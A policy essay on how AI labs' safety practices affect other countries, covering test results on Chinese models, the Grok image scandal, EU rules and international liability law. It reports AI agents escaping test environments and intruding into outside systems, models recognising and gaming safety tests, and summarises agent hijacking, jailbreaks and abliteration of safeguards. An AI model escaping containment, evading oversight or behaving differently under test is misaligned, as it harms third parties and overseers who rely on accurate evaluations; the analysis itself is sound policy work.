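Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim is correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that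 Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic has the best grades in the Index, so the review is a reason for caution about how much those grades show. The review covers only one lab, so it cannot establish whether others are better or worse. A lab that lets outsiders examine its confidential evidence exposes itself to criticism that a more secretive lab avoids. If governments or customers punished Anthropic for the result, other labs would have a reason to keep reviewers out.

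### American tests of Chinese models

Testing a model directly avoids some of the problems of relying on labs' written policies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, has done more direct testing of Chinese models than any other Western body that publishes its results. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic.

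NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The evaluation also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model complies despite its training to refuse. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

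These gaps are large, but they describe models from 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported mixed results. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks that an automated system kept improving for longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

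GLM-5.2's remaining weaknesses were in biology and in less obviously malicious cyber requests. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. When CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing software exploits but stated no malicious purpose, it never refused. Security professionals also write exploits to check whether a flaw is serious, so a model that refused every such task would obstruct legitimate work, as Hugging Face found in July.

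The UK AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, a larger model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Its cyber abilities were well below those of the strongest American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run any code it chose, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

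Kimi K3 is more capable than GLM-5.2, so the joint test shows that Chinese safeguards do not always improve with each new model. But the two institutes tested only cyber abilities and called the results preliminary. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audits AI models, examined whether Kimi K3 tends to misbehave and found that its measures of misalignment changed several-fold between two configurations of the model. Some apparent refusals came from filters that the hosting company had added, so they were not evidence about Moonshot.

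CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models has a similar complication. CAISI downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models through their developers' services, with the filters that ordinary customers face. Z.ai may also have filters on its own service, which the test would have missed. CAISI's method is right for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself, since it would not have Z.ai's filters either, but the method is a less fair measure of how careful Z.ai is.

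When CAISI tested safeguards on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, it compared them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the highest scores in the Index, but not with models from Meta or xAI. The results therefore show how Chinese labs compare with the best American practice, but are weak evidence of how they compare with American practice in general.

CAISI is also an interested party. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, it must evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff still recorded results that favour a Chinese model, and British involvement makes a purely American bias less likely in the Kimi K3 test.

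Others have drawn broader conclusions than the tests support. An article in Just Security cites five CAISI reports since January 2025 as evidence that the safeguards of Chinese models are "consistently weak", and argues that the United States should act directly to degrade China's AI developers. CAISI's report on Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covers capability, censorship and adoption but includes no tests of hijacking or jailbreaks. CAISI (2026) tested only the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

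All tests of this kind become less informative as models learn to recognise them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research in which Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American models within months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Anzen Research reports that Kimi K3 almost always recognised that it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a good result may partly reflect how realistic the test was. This would distort comparisons most when one country's models notice tests much more often than another's.

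### Disclosure and regulation in China

Chinese labs publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). That is about 95 releases per company, so the total must include many minor versions that would matter little. Comparing countries would also require the same count for American labs. In the United States too, CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the military academy at West Point, criticized developers in July for measuring safety privately, against standards they set themselves.

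Chinese labs may test more than they publish. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body with ties to the government, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and began a new round in 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* ranks it first among three Chinese evaluations for regular updates, partly because CAICT works with an industry alliance that gets companies to take part. This gives CAICT access, but companies that volunteer may also expect lenient reports.

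Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing, is better placed than most Western reviewers to follow what Chinese labs do, and it also has contacts in the United States. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that Concordia staff visited OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026 to brief employees and discuss international cooperation on AI risks. Concordia depends on good relations with labs in both countries, so it has some reason to be tactful about them, but it can correct misunderstandings that testing a downloaded model would not correct.

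None of the three Chinese companies in the Index has published its own safety framework. Reviewers thought that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation, and described the habit of leaving extreme risks to the government as "complete passivity". That criticism is fair if the rules are weak, but if the state enforces demanding rules, a lab that merely obeys them could be safer than one with an impressive policy that its managers can rewrite.

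Zheng Youde, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, summarises China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, the latest version of the government's guidance, in a column on Chinese-American cooperation (Zheng (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*). Under the framework, developers and regulators should watch for models that obtain resources without authority, get round safety protections, deceive their testers or break out of isolation. Precautions should depend on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. For low-risk products, the framework favours flexible rules and sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test products.

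The list of dangerous behaviours would cover the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment, so Chinese and American officials now worry about many of the same failures. It is less clear what the framework changes inside a lab. Zheng describes it as a set of categories and principles. A lab could accept all of them and still leave a test machine online overnight, unless regulators turn the principles into specific tests and check the results.

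Governments elsewhere have similar gaps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most countries had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing models, verifying compliance and holding developers to account. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report does not rank countries. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, whose government is among those with an interest in the outcome. Yi Zeng, who co-led the assessment, also graded companies for the Index.

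### How released weights carry a lab's choices abroad

When a lab keeps its model on its own servers, foreign users depend on the lab to keep it safe. Staff can quickly correct a fault for every customer and close the account of anyone who uses the model for crime. Once the lab publishes the weights, it can do neither for downloaded copies. It can release a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it.

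Users of open-weight models can also remove the safeguards by altering the weights, for example through abliteration, which suppresses the model's tendency to refuse. CAISI tested only what users can achieve through wording, so it treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. Better training at Z.ai would protect companies that run its model unmodified and make their agents harder to hijack, but it would do little to stop a criminal willing to alter the weights. The same is true of American open-weight models, so this part of the difference between Chinese and American labs comes from how they release their models, not from how carefully they train them.

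In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on how far Chinese models have spread in American business (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report followed a seven-month investigation, for which Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, provided documents and briefings. The chairs found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

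The investigation also found that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product it sells. A hospital in another country might buy booking software without knowing which lab trained the model inside it. If researchers later found a serious flaw in that model, nobody would know to warn the hospital. The chairs estimate that replacing such a model can take months of work.

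By one estimate, stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. In late September and early October, there were several break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Press reports said that the attacker had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This was malicious use, not loss of control, but it shows how a decision to release a model in one country can affect victims in another, regardless of who the attacker was or where the attack began.

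The chairs compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove, and want the United States to build competing open models. The title of their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), makes their view clear. Their worries about dependence, prices and Chinese influence are about national power and would remain even if the models were perfectly safe. The findings about tracking and safeguards are more convincing on their own, because CAISI describes the same weakness in safeguards and an open-weight model from any country would have it.

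Governments have little time to react once a lab decides to publish a model's weights. The British and American institutes released their findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the weights came out after the test. Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of such models exposes the limits of any approach that relies on developers to control the safeguards. An American rule about what labs must filter on their own services doesn't affect a model that a user runs at home.

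There is still a strong case for open weights. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own machines without asking Z.ai, and any university with enough computing power could check the results. Anzen Research published its logs and settings so that others could repeat its audit. By contrast, METR learned about the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic showed it confidential examples. But testing open weights reveals flaws in copies that are already in use, and testers cannot make the owners of those copies fix them.

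For countries without a frontier lab, open weights offer access that no foreign company or government can withdraw. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A hospital abroad that had built its services on that model would have suddenly lost them, but could have kept them running if it had used its own copy of GLM-5.2. A local developer can also adapt an open model to a language that large companies neglect, and keep patients' records in the country. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* expects the wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models to change which technology countries can use and whom they rely on, and recommends that policymakers study how people use the models before acting.

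Nobody can take these models back once they are released, which makes them valuable to poorer countries but also worries safety researchers. Most of the benefits, such as translation or help for clinics, do not need a model that can break into a company network. A government could therefore welcome most open releases and object to the few whose dangerous abilities go well beyond what is already available. That requires someone to test models more than four days before the weights are public.

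### Weak safeguards and strong models

The danger from weak safeguards depends on what the model can do. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models, with their filters switched off, completed it in six or seven. If Kimi K3 never refuses, an attacker who uses it has a 10% chance of success per attempt. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, safeguards would have to stop six out of every seven attempts to reduce the attacker's chance to the same 10%. A lab with a stronger model therefore needs much better safeguards to pose the same risk.

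Someone who runs Kimi K3 privately can retry an attack as often as their computing budget allows, and ten independent attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. A customer of a closed service might lose their account if they tried that many times. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attack, so the chance of success against a real company would be lower.

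Chinese labs are also catching up in some dangerous capabilities. According to the House report, an American lab found in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American lab competes with Z.ai, but NIST also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The weak safeguards that were a minor problem on last year's DeepSeek models would be a serious problem on a model this capable.

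Containment and monitoring do more than refusals to prevent loss of control, but the comparisons cover them worst. The Index relies on labs' own accounts of them, CAISI's tests of downloaded models cannot detect them, and METR's review examined them at only one company. They also matter most at the labs with the strongest models, which are still mainly American. The evidence indicates that three American labs lead in documented practice, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lead in the safeguards CAISI tested. It does not show that this lead is large enough to make up for the greater power of the models those labs must contain.

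A country that wants to reduce its exposure would ask different things of different labs. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot could gain a good deal from steps that other labs have worked out, such as publishing safety results before launch and giving outside testers more time before releasing weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have already taken many of those steps, but they mostly lack independent checking of how they handle their models before release. Foreign tools or training would add little there unless they came with access.

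## What affected countries can do alone: regulation and the law on cross-border harm

The case for helping foreign labs assumes that a country can't protect itself with its own laws alone. In early 2026, many governments tried to do so at the same time, after weak safeguards at an American company harmed people in many countries.

### The Grok images

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let all users of its chatbot, Grok, generate and edit images (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). Grok also works inside Musk's social network X. Users soon found that they could give Grok a photograph of a real person and tell it to undress that person.

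The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, also counted sexualised images of men and children. It classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days would be sexualised.

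About 23,000 of those appeared to show children. This estimate is based on roughly 100 sampled images, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The centre did not assess whether the people shown had consented (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*), so the 3 million is not a count of victims.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on January 5. X limited the image tool to paying subscribers at the end of that week. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia blocked it on January 11 (Daily Sabah, *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. X restricted the tool again on January 14, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). On January 16, California's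 attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing to stop the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The EU opened its own case on January 26.

Each authority could deal with only part of the problem. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia made it harder for residents to use Grok, but did not stop someone in another country from using it to edit a photograph of a Malaysian woman. Both blocks were also temporary, as was a ban in the Philippines, according to Reuters' *Musk's X investigated by EU over Grok sexualised images after public outcry* (2026).

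British law covered the sharing of images on X better than their creation elsewhere. The Online Safety Act applies to services where users see one another's content, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the illegal images people made with the standalone Grok service. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. But in a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom called it "particularly challenging" to recover money from foreign sites with no British assets (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). If such a site cuts off British users, Ofcom can't get a blocking order just because the fine is unpaid.

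The European Commission had no direct way to act against an AI system like Grok in January, because the EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force (Heise, *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*). It instead used the Digital Services Act, which covers X as a large online platform. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that this law should have prevented the scandal over Grok's sexual deepfakes, since it requires such platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

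California had more direct authority, because xAI is American and creating such images of children is a crime in the state. But on November 23, ten months after Bonta's letter, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. Rankin reports that Virginia accuses them of misleading the public about the January fixes. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

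The company's solution was to block the images where they are illegal. X tightened the tool twice within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, so Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* slightly overstates the case when it concludes that nobody effectively stopped the images. But according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

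The formal cases have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, with no findings, and in early December Vergnolle described the Commission's Grok case as undecided. In July the Commission got X to agree to a plan for correcting violations of EU rules (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). Pressure from a large market can therefore work, but the plan did not settle the Grok case.

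This was misuse of a product rather than loss of control, since Grok made the images at users' request. It still shows how one lab's safety practice can affect people far away. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

Regulators had two advantages in this case that they would lack after many accidents with agents. The harm was public within days, whereas OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover its model's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal. The company in this case could also switch off a feature in one country, which is not possible with an agent that has escaped from a test.

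### How a large market can bind foreign labs

The EU has since closed part of the gap in its rules. On December 2, 2026, it began applying a ban on AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Because the ban is part of the AI Act, the Commission no longer needs a link to a social network to act.

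For loss of control, the Act's duties on general-purpose models matter more. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots and agents, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

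An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

For general-purpose models, the more precise deadlines are in the code of practice of July 2025, which labs can sign to help show that they comply with the Act:

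| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

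The deadlines run from the day the lab learns that its model was involved. If the Medicare intrusion had happened to a ministry in the EU and counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a five-day limit would have cut about three weeks from the almost four that OpenAI waited after discovering it. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before the discovery. Such a deadline can even discourage a lab from reviewing its old test runs. Developers' duty to track incidents should counter this, but regulators can hardly check compliance without seeing the logs. The report also goes to European authorities, so a victim in Australia might still hear nothing.

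The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company's incentive to comply depends on how much it would lose by leaving. Suppose compliance costs a lab $10 million a year, and the lab earns a yearly profit of $200 million in the EU and $2 million in a small country that adopts the same rule. The lab will comply in the EU but leave the small country, unless the work it has already done for the EU also meets the small country's requirements.

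How much one country's rules help people elsewhere depends on the type of precaution. xAI could filter images country by country, so a strict law in one place did little for people in others. But a lab can't contain an AI agent for Europe alone, so if European rules lead it to isolate its test machines properly, people in Australia and Brazil are safer too, even though their governments did nothing.

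A penalty for skipping a precaution can also be more effective than a penalty for causing an accident. Suppose the extra month of testing costs a lab $10 million and lowers the chance of a $3 billion accident by one percentage point. If the lab's turnover is $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million. If the lab had to pay this only after an accident, testing would save it $3 million in expected fines and $3 million in its own expected damage. That is less than the $10 million cost, so it would skip the month. But if the regulator could fine it for skipping the month, and had a 5% chance of catching it, testing would save the lab $15 million in expected fines, which is more than the testing costs. The Commission can fine developers for neglecting their duties before anyone is hurt, but only if it discovers the neglect.

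A lab that sells nothing in the EU has no European revenue to lose and may have no assets there for the Commission to seize, but its AI agents can still reach European servers. Publishing weights for anyone to download can count as putting a model on the EU market, though this does little to help the Commission collect a fine from such a lab.

Even a lab that sells widely in the EU may keep a research model unreleased. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and nearly all the accidents of 2026 began at that stage. The exemption is limited, because developers must deal with systemic risks throughout a model's life and tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. It is unclear how these limits apply to a prototype that its developer never meant to release and that escaped from an isolated test, like the one that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI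 did send the Commission a report on the DseWiki incident, so the uncertainty has not prevented all reporting.

### The duty of states to prevent transboundary harm

When a country's own law doesn't reach a foreign lab, its government can complain to the lab's government. The classic precedent concerns a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state has the right to let its territory be a source of fumes that seriously injure another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada paid compensation even though a private company had caused the damage. The tribunal also required the smelter to install monitoring equipment and limit its emissions, which did more than the compensation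 to prevent future damage.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty more fully in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm abroad, including those with only a small chance of disaster. The state where the activity takes place should require prior authorisation and a risk assessment, consult the states that might be affected, and notify them without delay in an emergency.

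Governments have not turned the articles into a treaty, though some of the duties in them also exist in customary law. The articles cover only harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences". Fumes clearly qualify, but an AI agent's intrusion into a server may not, unless it leads to something like a power cut or a missed operation.

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) applies the law on cross-border harm to AI. Without a special treaty, a state must exercise due diligence, meaning it must make a proper effort to prevent harm to its neighbours. The standard depends on the type of activity, scientific knowledge at the time and the state's capabilities. A state that has made this effort is not responsible for accidents or for the acts of rogue individuals. It must still notify countries that may be affected, but Chesterman warns that notification may not be enough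 to avert a catastrophe.

Some treaties make states liable for harm even if they took care to prevent it. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state is "absolutely liable" for damage on the Earth's surface caused by objects launched from its territory. A similar rule for AI would mean that affected countries didn't have to prove a state had failed to take due care, but the states with frontier labs would have to agree to it.

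In July 2025 the International Court of Justice strengthened the general duty in an advisory opinion on climate change. The court found that states must use all the means available to them to keep activities under their jurisdiction from causing significant harm to the climate, and that the standard of diligence is stringent. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even though many other states also contribute to the damage. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment. A country harmed by an AI accident could use its reasoning about private companies, but would first have to persuade a court that the duty applies to software.

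### Applying the duty to a private lab

Suppose country B brings a claim against country A over the agent that caused B's clinics to lose two days of appointments. B can't treat the lab's conduct as A's own, because states aren't directly responsible for what private companies do. B has to argue that A failed to supervise the lab, and Chesterman agrees that such a failure is attributable to the state.

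Harm is easier to attribute to a state when a government body runs the test. A state is responsible for its agencies even when they exceed their authority, and in Chesterman's view this covers an agency's AI systems when they go beyond what it intended. If Claude Mythos 5 had done serious damage in another country during the UK AI Security Institute's test, Britain would have had a weaker defence on attribution than the United States would have had over OpenAI's agents.

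B must also show that A could have foreseen the danger. A few years ago, A might have argued that the risk of AI agents escaping was speculative. A government with frontier labs can hardly argue that after the incidents of 2026, and each new report weakens the argument further. The foreseeability requirement gives B a reason to send A its warnings in writing. Unfortunately, it also gives A's officials a reason to avoid questioning their labs closely.

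Even if the danger was foreseeable, A may have done as much as other governments do. Most of the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed lack stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A could cite this as evidence that its supervision was normal. B would reply that the standard depends on capability, so a country with the world's strongest labs should do more than one that only buys their products.

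To prove causation, B needs to trace the intrusion to the lab, but the lab holds most of the logs. Chesterman suggests a worldwide requirement that the conduct of AI systems remain traceable to an entity present in at least one state. This would make tracing easier, but B must also show that better supervision would have prevented the accident.

It can be hard for B to prove that A's carelessness caused an accident, even when A was clearly too careless. In the basic model of safety effort, A's disregard for losses abroad raises the chance of an accident from 5% to 9%. If an accident happens, there is a 44% chance that proper care would have prevented it, so B would lose under a rule that requires proof that this was more likely than not. B's claim would be much stronger with specific evidence, such as proof that the lab's staff had ignored an alert about the agent, as OpenAI's responders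 did in June 2026.

The harm must be significant, meaning more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Two days of lost appointments might qualify, particularly if patients became sicker. The Medicare intrusion probably would not on the known facts, because OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached patients' records. But the duty covers risk as well as damage, so B could complain about A's poor supervision before an accident if the possible harm was grave enough, without having to trace an intrusion.

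If B succeeds on all these points, it can demand that A correct its failure and pay compensation, but it may not find a court to hear the claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Chesterman considers enforcement the biggest obstacle for international law in this area. He also thinks weak enforcement has a purpose, since fewer states would sign up to stricter laws. The Trail dispute reached a tribunal because both governments agreed to arbitrate, and the final award came more than a decade after the American government took up the farmers' complaints.

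### Suing the lab

The clinics and their patients could instead sue the lab. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that cross-border harm is a normal result of how companies build and supply AI, and that national liability law is increasingly inadequate to deal with it. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. A patient who receives bad advice may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

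Victims must also establish which court can hear the case and which country's law applies, and they often have to prove fault in an AI system that is hard to explain. Even a simple claim may never reach court. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, but did not go through with it.

A right to compensation that few foreign victims can use also does little to make labs more careful. In the basic model, full liability to foreign victims would cut the risk of an accident from 9% to 5%. If victims recover only a tenth of their losses, A's side bears 28% of the damage, compared with 20% without liability, and the risk falls only to 8.6%.

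Tran looks to other industries for ways to improve this. Nuclear plant operators are strictly liable, so victims don't have to prove fault, and all claims go to the operator. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, private insurance covers at least the first €700 million. The operator's state provides at least another €500 million, and the member states together add €300 million. If an accident cost €2 billion, these minimum amounts would leave €500 million uncovered.

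A scheme of this size would be ample for accidents like those of 2026. But Stix and colleagues put the damage at $30 billion in the least costly of the detailed loss-of-control scenarios they found, and the scheme would cover only about a twentieth of that. Compulsory insurance would still help, because without it a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Insurers could also charge careless labs more, if they could tell which labs were careless.

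The nuclear liability conventions fit AI poorly in some respects. They channel claims to the plant's operator, who is easy to identify, but an accident with an AI agent may involve the lab that trained the model, a company that adapted it and a customer that gave it access to a server. Channelling every claim to the customer could ruin a small business for a fault it couldn't have detected, while channelling them all to the lab could make it pay for changes it never approved. The conventions also send claims to the courts of the country where the accident occurred. If an agent escaped from a test machine in one country and harmed a clinic in another, that could be either country.

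During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. The same approach could help victims of AI accidents in countries with weak courts. But governments had a strong public reason to support rapid vaccination, while most AI development serves private profit. Tran warns that public compensation could make taxpayers cover the losses while companies keep the gains. In the basic model, a compensation scheme would also not raise A's effort unless the lab or A's government paid for it.

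Tran doesn't propose a specific institution, and expects rivalry between the United States and China to make an agreement difficult. For now, the most realistic improvements are national. A court in B can order a lab to pay if the lab has assets there, and B can make insurance a condition of selling to its hospitals.

### Which harms a country can limit by itself

| Source of harm | What a country can do alone | What it can't control |
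|---|---|---|
| A fault in a foreign AI service | Test the service before hospitals buy it, require insurance and a backup, suspend its use | Failures that tests miss |
| Foreign products that people use to abuse its residents | Block the product, prosecute local users, fine a company with local sales | Users in other countries |
| Weak safeguards on downloaded models | Regulate local businesses and public bodies that run the models | Copies abroad and people who remove the safeguards |
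| Agents that escape from a foreign lab | Secure important systems, watch for intrusions, have staff ready for warnings | The lab's containment and monitoring, and when it reports |
| A rival lab's haste | Enforce safety rules on its own labs | The commercial cost of being slower |

Countries are best able to shield themselves from the risks of AI services they choose to buy. A small country can refuse a risky product, and a large one can often make the developer improve it. Refusing a product means losing a useful service, which may be a serious loss for a country with few alternatives.

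Defence at home can also help against agents. If a clinic has fixed a security flaw, an agent cannot get in through it, whichever lab the agent came from. The fix also helps against criminals. But the agents got past even Hugging Face's defences. And, as with the dykes, protecting every clinic may cost more than containing the agents at a few labs.

The hardest cases are research models that labs haven't put on the market and agents from labs with no business in the affected country. Product bans don't reach them, fines may be impossible to collect, and a claim under international law could take years. The lab's own government can inspect the lab and order it to stop, so other countries depend on that government or on the lab's voluntary cooperation. An agreement to report accidents promptly, like the one states made for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, could at least help those countries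 respond sooner.

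## What nuclear safety after Chernobyl shows

Governments made that agreement because of an accident during a safety test. In the early hours of April 26, 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. They had switched off several safety systems for the test and went ahead even though the reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that is unstable at low power because the nuclear reaction can speed up as cooling water turns to steam. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the tips of the control rods briefly strengthened the reaction, and the reactor exploded.

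Soviet engineers had noticed the problem with the control rods in 1983, but nobody had made the danger clear to the operators. The reactor also had no containment structure, the steel-lined concrete dome that is the last barrier in a severe accident. According to *Nuclear Safety* (2000), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, Soviet designers put production ahead of safety and trusted people to step in before anything went wrong. International investigators at first mainly blamed the operators, but in 1992 they put more of the blame on the design. There is a similar dispute over whether carelessness or training methods caused the AI accidents of 2026.

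### Who found out, and who paid

The Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on April 27 but did not warn other countries. On the morning of April 28, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Staff looked for a leak in their own plant until measurements elsewhere and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of an accident. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a short statement.

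The fallout contaminated more than 60,000 square miles of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, and smaller amounts spread over Eastern Europe and Scandinavia. Britain restricted the sale and movement of sheep on almost 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. Foreign donors later paid for most of the work to enclose the ruined reactor. The work cost €2.2 billion, of which the EU gave about €432 million, according to the European Court of Auditors' *International nuclear safety cooperation* (2026). No government brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union.

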